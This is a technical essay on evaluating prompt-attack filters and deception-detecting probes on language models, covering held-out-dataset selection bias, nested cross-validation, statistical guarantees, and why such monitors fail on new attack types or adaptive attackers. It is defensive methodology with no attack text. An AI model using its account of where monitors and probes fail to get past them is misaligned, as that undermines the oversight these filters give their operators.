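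E_p[w(x) · L(f(x), y)] = E_q[L(f(x), y)], with w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

If emails make up 10% of the familiar data and 40% of the new data, each error on an email gets a weight of four. The weighted error is an unbiased estimate of the error on the new domain, provided that both domains follow the same labelling rule and that every kind of new input also occurs in the familiar data. The second condition often fails for prompts, and no weight can make up for a format missing from the familiar data. A few examples with huge weights can also dominate the estimate, which increases its variance. Kaichao You and colleagues reduce this variance by computing the weights from a network's internal features, where the domains overlap more.

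### How much the winning score is inflated

Suppose a developer compares 20 equally good models on seven held-out datasets. Each model's score on each dataset differs from its true average by independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, so its average over the seven datasets has a standard deviation of 5/√7, or 1.9 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring model therefore looks, on average, 1.87 × 1.9, or about 3.5 points, better than it is.

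More candidates increase the inflation slowly, and more datasets reduce it.

| Equally good models | 3 datasets | 7 datasets | 17 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 points | 1.1 points | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 3.4 points | 2.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 5.4 points | 3.5 points | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 7.2 points | 4.7 points | 3.0 points |

Only noise that differs between the models affects selection. A hard dataset that lowers every score by 10 points doesn't change which model wins or by how much. Similar models also tend to fail on the same datasets. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, choosing the top scorer inflates its score half as much as it would if the errors were uncorrelated.

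Selection still helps if some models are better than others. If the true averages of the 20 models also have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, the highest-scoring model is on average 2.5 points better than a random candidate, and its score is on average another 2.5 points too high. The developer should use that model but expect it to perform worse than its score suggests.

The noise can easily exceed 5 points for prompt filters. In Fomin's results, the difference between the end-of-message token in layer 27 and the last token in layer 31 has a standard deviation of 15 points across the 17 datasets. If the noise is independent, each combination of token and layer has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The plain averages of the two combinations are 81.4% and 80.9%, a difference far too small to show which is better.

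### Selection in two probe studies

Fomin's held-out AUCs for Gemma and Qwen are inflated in this way because Fomin used the same datasets to choose the layer and token position. The true gaps between held-out and cross-validated performance are therefore probably somewhat larger. For Llama, Fomin used the final layer by default, even though layer 27 had a higher weighted accuracy (82.3% against 81.8%), so the main Llama result has little or no inflation of this kind.

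Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) took more care in a study of deception but did not avoid the problem entirely. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, they trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to distinguish instructions to be honest from instructions to deceive. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, so the main choice was the wording. They selected the probe with the best average on 50 examples from each of three datasets, then tested it on ten datasets, including those three.

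They did not reuse the 150 examples, which prevents the most direct form of score inflation. But the selected model could still suit the three datasets used to choose it better than it suits others. An average over the other seven, which played no part in the selection, would be a less biased estimate of performance on a new kind of deception.

| Probe | Mean AUC, ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard wording | 0.689 |
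| Best average on the selection examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The selection datasets were also small. With 25 honest and 25 deceptive answers in each, an AUC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06, and the average over three datasets has a standard error of about 0.04. Both are larger than the improvement of 0.032, although comparing probes on the same examples cancels some of the noise. One of the three datasets barely helped distinguish good probes, because the standard wording already scored 0.984 on it.

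Natarajan and colleagues make clear that the value of 0.797 comes from oracle selection. To test whether the winners were just lucky, they chose the best of 16 probes on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Much of the advantage therefore reflects real differences between the probes, but this was not a test on new data because both halves came from the same dataset.

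They also suggest, on weaker evidence, that a developer who knows the type of deception in advance could reach this level. On synthetic data for 16 types of deception, the matching probe was among the best three in eight cases, compared with three expected by chance. Matching therefore helps, but a developer who relied on it would have missed the top three in half the cases.

### Nested selection

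To remove the inflation, the developer has to repeat the whole selection without the dataset used for the final score. For K datasets, nested selection works as follows.

1. Set aside one dataset.
2. Run LODO on the other K − 1 datasets for every candidate setting, and choose the setting with the best average.
3. Train on all K − 1 datasets with that setting, and score the result on the dataset set aside.
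4. Do the same for every other dataset, and report the average of the K scores.
5. Run ordinary LODO on all K datasets to choose the final setting, then train the final classifier on all of them.

The developer should report the average from step 4, not the best average from step 5. Different settings may perform best for different datasets in step 2, so the reported score describes the whole procedure of choosing settings and training. It may slightly underestimate the final classifier's performance, because each earlier choice of settings and each earlier classifier uses fewer datasets than the final one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the same structure in DomainBed, hiding the test domain before choosing settings on the others.

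Fomin's results for Llama allow a rough version of this calculation. Over all 17 datasets, the end-of-message token in layer 27 has the best weighted accuracy of the seven combinations of token and layer, 82.3%. It remains the best if any one dataset other than LLMail is set aside. Without LLMail, the last token in layer 31 has the best accuracy, but it scores only 29.1% on LLMail, where the end-of-message token in layer 27 scores 84.0%. LLMail makes up 9.5% of the prompts, so the estimated accuracy falls by 5.2 points, to 77.1%.

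Full nesting would also remove LLMail from the training data of the probes used to make the choice. The size of the drop is very uncertain because it comes from a single dataset. But the drop shows that the 82.3% depended on seeing LLMail before choosing, which a developer facing a new kind of attack could not do.

Step 2 takes most of the computation. A classifier trained without datasets A and B can help choose settings for both the test on A and the test on B, so 20 settings and 17 datasets (136 pairs) require 2,720 training runs. Another 340 runs, each leaving out one dataset, supply the classifiers for step 3 and the scores for step 5. The final classifier brings the total to 3,061 runs, compared with 341 for ordinary LODO selection. At three minutes per run, a linear probe would take about six days on one machine. Most large networks would require far too much computation.

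A fixed test set requires far fewer runs. The company could run LODO for 20 settings on its eight training and validation datasets, retrain once with the best setting and score the result on the four test datasets. This takes 161 runs and also avoids the inflation, as long as the company doesn't change the filter after seeing the test scores. However, the estimate is noisier because it rests on four datasets instead of 17.

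## What selection on held-out datasets can guarantee

A developer who picks the filter with the best held-out score hopes that it will also do well on next year's data. Probability theory gives a limited guarantee of this if the held-out datasets and next year's data are independent draws from the same meta-distribution, and if the developer fixes the candidate models before seeing any held-out scores. These conditions rarely hold in full, and developers of prompt filters usually have so few datasets that the guarantee is very weak even when they do.

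### A guarantee about the average

Suppose a developer scores M candidate models on K held-out datasets that none of them trained on. Let sₖ be one model's accuracy on dataset k, as a number between 0 and 1, and let μ be its average accuracy over the whole meta-distribution. The datasets are independent draws, so the K scores are independent and each has the expected value μ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded numbers, then gives

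P( |(s₁ + … + s_K)/K − μ| > ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2Kε²)

The chance that at least one of the M models is off by more than ε is at most M times as large. Setting 2M·e^(−2Kε²) equal to δ, the risk the developer will accept, and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2K) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model's average held-out score is within ε of its true average. Because this bound holds for all M models at once, it holds for whichever one the developer selects.

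With 20 models, 17 datasets and δ = 0.05, ln(800) is 6.68 and ε is √(6.68/34), or 0.44. A filter that averages 80% on the held-out datasets might have a true average as low as 36%. The table gives the margin in percentage points for δ = 0.05.

| Candidate models | 7 datasets | 17 datasets | 29 datasets | 100 datasets | Datasets needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 33 | 25 | 14 | 738 |
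| 20 | 69 | 44 | 34 | 18 | 1,337 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 56 | 43 | 23 | 2,120 |

The guarantee for the choice of model is weaker still. The winner's score may be ε too high and the best model's score ε too low, so the winner may be up to 2ε worse than the best model. With 20 models and 17 datasets, 2ε is 89 points. With 20 models and the two validation datasets in the company's plan, the margin is over 100 points, so there is no guarantee.

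The bound also doesn't cover a 21st filter that the developer builds after seeing the first 20 fail on LLMail, because the held-out scores influenced that filter's design.

Adding prompts to the 17 datasets doesn't narrow the margin, because K is the number of datasets. Even if the developer knew a filter's exact accuracy on each of them, the next dataset could be very different. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) develops a theory of training on several domains, where the same limit applies. In the version of its error bound given in a survey, *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021), one term shrinks as each domain gets more examples, but the others shrink only as the number of domains grows.

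Hoeffding's inequality is a worst-case bound, so it allows for a model that scores 0% on half of all datasets and 100% on the rest, a standard deviation of 50 points. The 17 held-out accuracies that Fomin reports for Llama-3.1-8B have a standard deviation of 16 points. If the average is roughly normally distributed, the 95% margin for one model with that spread is about 8 points, compared with 33 under Hoeffding's inequality. For 20 models with a similar spread, it is about 14 points instead of 44.

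These narrower margins are more realistic but aren't guarantees, because 17 datasets may not reveal the full spread. A kind of data that makes up 5% of the meta-distribution will be missing from 17 random datasets 42% of the time.

The bound applies to a fixed holdout. In LODO, the scores are not independent, because each comes from a different classifier and each dataset helps train the classifiers tested on the others. For the same reason, the variance formula that Afendras and Markatou derive for their own estimator contains several covariance terms.

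A similar bound still holds for LODO if training is stable, meaning that replacing one training dataset changes the accuracy on any held-out dataset by at most β. McDiarmid's inequality, which generalises Hoeffding's, then gives a margin 1 + (K − 1)β times as large. With 17 datasets and a β of 5 points, the margin grows from 44 points to 80.

Experiments also give little reason to expect a reliable gain from selecting on a handful of domains. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) used two image benchmarks to develop a selection rule. The rule keeps the 16 of 64 settings that do best in training-domain validation, then picks the one with the highest score on left-out training domains after subtracting a penalty for variation between domains. Zaveri then froze the rule and tested it on 14 domains from two other benchmarks, one of wildlife photos and one of car interiors.

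The rule beat ordinary training-domain validation by 0.1 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0, but did worse on nine of the 14 domains. It gained 2.7 points at one wildlife location and lost 4.3 points on one car. In all 14 cases, the chosen settings had scored better on the left-out training domains. The selection therefore worked as intended, but better scores on those domains didn't reliably lead to better scores on the test domain. As Zaveri notes, the interval is too wide to show that the two methods are equally good. The experiment also had only three or nine training domains to select on, so it doesn't rule out a gain with more.

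### A guarantee about bad cases

A classifier with a good average can still fail completely on some datasets. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) point out in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that an average error of 25% could mean no errors on three quarters of domains and only errors on the rest. A developer may care more about the chance that the classifier fails badly on the next dataset than about its average error.

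For a single fixed model, we can bound the probability that the next dataset scores lower than all K datasets already scored if the datasets are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. Each of the K + 1 datasets is then equally likely to have the lowest score, so the next one scores below all the others with probability at most 1/(K + 1). For K = 17, this is 1/18, or 5.6%. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) and *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) use similar reasoning to predict observations from a new group, such as a new patient.

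The lowest of Fomin's 17 accuracies was 42.8%, on HarmBench, and the second lowest was 55.8%. If one fixed filter had these scores, its accuracy on the next dataset would be below 42.8% with probability at most 5.6%, and below 55.8% with probability at most 11.1%. (For LODO scores this is only approximate, since 17 different classifiers produced them.)

The guarantee limits how often a new dataset scores below the pool's previous minimum, but not how far below. David and colleagues later added eleven datasets to Fomin's pool, and the same type of probe scored far below 42.8% on at least two of them, APIGen-MT and xLAM. If all 28 datasets were exchangeable, two or more of the added datasets would score below the original minimum about 15% of the time, so these results could be chance. A more likely explanation is that both datasets consist of harmless tool use, which Fomin's pool lacked.

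This guarantee no longer holds if the developer uses the same datasets to choose the filter. Suppose 20 filters are equally good, their scores vary independently, and the developer picks the one whose worst score on the 17 datasets is highest. Selection inflates the winner's scores on those 17 datasets but not on the next one, so the chance that its next score is lower than all 17 rises from 5.6% to 19%. Without assumptions about how the filters' scores vary, the only upper limit on this chance is M/(K + 1) for M filters and K datasets. Here that is 20/18, which is more than 1 and so guarantees nothing. To restore the guarantee, the developer has to score the winner on datasets that weren't used to choose it. With the company's four test datasets, the chance that the next score is lower than all four is at most one in five.

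Another guarantee still holds after selection if the developer sets a pass mark in advance, such as 70% accuracy. A filter that would miss the mark on more than a share γ of the datasets in the meta-distribution passes on all K held-out datasets with probability at most (1 − γ)^K. The chance that any of M such filters passes on all K is at most M(1 − γ)^K. With 20 filters and 17 datasets, setting this bound to 5% gives a γ of about 30%. A developer whose chosen filter passes on all 17 can therefore be 95% confident that it would pass on at least 70% of new datasets. To raise that share to 95% with the same confidence, the developer needs 117 held-out datasets.

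Dwork and colleagues study guarantees of this type when the learner chooses from infinitely many classifiers instead of 20. They assume that at least one classifier does acceptably on every domain, and their algorithm minimises the worst error over the training domains. The number of domains it needs grows at most roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of classifiers is. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has a VC dimension of 4,097, so the general bound is in the thousands of domains, though far fewer are enough if the domains are similar.

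### Why some assumption is unavoidable

All these guarantees assume that the old and new datasets come from the same population. One alternative is to compare the new domain directly with the old one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that, apart from a term for finite samples,

error on new domain ≤ error on old domain + d/2 + λ

Here d measures how much the inputs differ between the two domains. Any two classifiers of the chosen type disagree on some share of the inputs in each domain, and d is twice the largest possible difference between those two shares. The other term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on the two domains that a single classifier of that type can have.

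Their example is a spam filter trained on some users' email and given to a new user. The new user's emails may look different, which raises d. If the new user also disagrees with the others about what counts as spam, λ is large, and no amount of the others' email will produce a good filter.

Developers can estimate d from unlabelled data by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. For prompt datasets, the estimate is usually so large that the bound is useless. If a linear classifier can tell the new dataset from the old ones with 5% error, d/2 is at least 0.9, so the bound allows an error of 90% or more. The filter may still do well, since the differences between the datasets may have nothing to do with attacks. Developers also can't estimate λ without labels from the new domain, so they have to assume it is small.

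*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows why weaker assumptions fail. In an example adapted from the paper, inputs lie at positions 0 to 11 on a line. The old domain contains the odd positions, all benign, and the new domain contains the even ones, all malicious. The available classifiers label everything to the left of some cutoff as malicious. A classifier that makes no errors on the old domain needs a cutoff no higher than 1, so it misses at least five of the six malicious inputs in the new domain.

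In this example, both domains share a labelling rule and their inputs are closely interleaved. Each domain has a perfect classifier, but no classifier does well on both. The paper proves that, without labels from the new domain, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed just because the domains share a labelling rule and have similar inputs. A shared labelling rule and a classifier that does well on both domains aren't enough either. Reweighting the old data to resemble the new can help or harm greatly, and the available data may not show which.

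Selection on held-out datasets still requires an assumption. It replaces an assumption about how one new domain relates to the old ones with an assumption about the population that all of them come from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider model selection a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. They likewise argue that it always requires assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data, and that it is not clear in advance which assumptions are right.

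### Where the conditions fail

Assuming a meta-distribution is reasonable in some fields. Blanchard and colleagues discuss a laboratory test that measures thousands of individual cells in a patient's blood sample. An expert has to mark the cells of the type needed for a diagnosis. Each patient's cells have a different distribution, but laboratories see dozens of cases a day and keep the data from past cases. The next patient is plausibly drawn from the same population as last month's patients.

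Prompt datasets have no comparable source. A dataset exists because a researcher found a type of attack interesting, or because a company ran a contest or released its data. It is hard to describe a population from which Mosscap's password games and a particular company's support emails are both random draws. Merging related datasets and looking for varied ones makes the pool more useful, but the pool still isn't a random sample.

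Attackers break the independence condition because they choose their prompts in response to the filter. Suppose a filter catches no attacks in 10% of attack datasets and 95% of attacks in the rest, averaging about 85%. An attacker who finds the weakness will use it every time, so the filter will catch none of that attacker's prompts. Fomin therefore warns that a small gap between cross-validation and LODO does not guarantee safety in use, and cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who got past twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks.

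Ordinary traffic changes too, as a company adds customers, languages and tools. Exchangeability requires that the order of the datasets carry no information, but when traffic drifts, the newest datasets resemble future traffic more than the oldest do. An average that gives a 2023 dataset the same weight as a 2026 one may measure performance on a mix of traffic that no longer occurs.

Finally, the guarantees concern agreement with the labels, which may capture the wrong concept. Many deception datasets consist of lies that researchers instructed a model to tell. With a thousand such datasets, a developer could estimate a probe's accuracy on instructed lies very precisely and still know little about its accuracy on lies that a model tells without being instructed to.

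### When held-out datasets are too pessimistic

The opposite complaint is that held-out datasets make the test unfairly hard. If all of a company's future traffic came from the ten datasets in the toy case, the format reader would always be right and the content reader would be right 80% of the time. Selecting on held-out datasets would lead the company to choose the content reader and lose 20 percentage points of accuracy.

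Ecologists have argued about this for years. They predict quantities such as the mass of vegetation across a region from measurements at a few places, and nearby places tend to be similar. Many therefore use *spatial cross-validation*, which keeps test locations far from training locations, much as LODO keeps whole datasets apart. For one map of forest biomass in central Africa, the share of variance explained ranged from 14% to 53%, depending on the evaluation method.

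Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, tested this method on a biomass map of part of the Amazon basin. They treated the map as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error everywhere. They drew 500 training locations, fitted a model and estimated its error in several ways, and repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns.

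Random folds gave nearly unbiased estimates when the training locations were spread over the whole area, but overly optimistic ones when the locations were clustered. Spatial cross-validation was too pessimistic, and one version, which excluded all training data within 350 km of each test location, severely overestimated the error under every sampling pattern. Wadoux and colleagues explain that spatial cross-validation tests a model only on places far from its training data, although much of the map may be close to that data. They recommend measuring accuracy on a new random sample from the whole area.

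Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, replied that nobody is likely to collect such a sample for the whole world. Existing measurements cluster in Europe and North America, and within those regions around heavily studied areas. They argue that the test should reproduce the distances from the training data at which the model will be used. Where the data contain no such distances, nobody can assess the model's accuracy, and the map should be greyed out there.

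In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) reran the Amazon simulation with two more sampling patterns, including one in which the model had to predict a new region. They also tried a method that chooses folds so that the distances between test and training locations match those the model will face. This method gave reliable estimates for every pattern except the new region, where even spatial folds were too optimistic.

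The two replies share an author, but the simulation supports both sides of the dispute. When a model will fill gaps between well-spread data, random folds are suitable and held-out testing can be too pessimistic. Separated folds suit a model that will be applied somewhere the data don't cover, although held-out testing can still be too optimistic in that case.

A prompt filter's false positive rate depends on how much of its traffic is unlike its training data. Fomin's probe flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when trained without them. If 80% of a company's email were as similar to the filter's training data as in the first case, and 20% as different as in the second, the expected false positive rate would be 0.8 × 0.8% + 0.2 × 17.4%, or about 4%. The first score alone would underestimate that rate about fivefold, and the second would overestimate it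 about fourfold. The company can roughly estimate the two shares by measuring how much its unlabelled traffic differs from the training data.

### What adversarial testing and monitoring add

Fomin recommends combining LODO with adversarial evaluation and continued red-teaming, in which people look for inputs that defeat the filter. Red-teamers search for the worst cases instead of sampling typical ones, so their findings don't depend on a meta-distribution. A single success proves that the filter has a weakness, but finding nothing is weaker evidence that the filter is robust, because the result depends on the red-teamers' skill, time and knowledge of the filter.

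Monitoring gives the company a random sample of the prompts its filter receives, which public datasets cannot provide. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to prompts instead of datasets. To estimate one fixed filter's accuracy to within 5 points with 95% confidence, the company needs 738 randomly chosen and correctly labelled prompts, whereas the same guarantee for new datasets requires 738 datasets.

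Such a sample estimates the false positive rate well but the rate of missed attacks poorly. If one prompt in a thousand is malicious, 738 prompts will contain fewer than one attack on average, and finding 400 attacks would mean labelling about 400,000 prompts. The company can reduce the work by sampling suspicious prompts more often. As Wadoux and colleagues explain, this type of sample requires only that every unit have a known, non-zero chance of selection. The company could label one in ten high-scoring prompts and one in ten thousand of the rest, then weight each labelled prompt by the inverse of its chance of selection. The estimate would be unbiased, but noisy if many attacks had low scores.

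New labelled datasets can also help detect drift. If a fixed filter has been scored on 17 datasets and the next two are exchangeable with them, the chance that each of the two sets a new low is 1/18 × 1/19, or about 0.3%. A company that sees this should suspect that its traffic or its attackers have changed, and should stop relying on the old held-out average.
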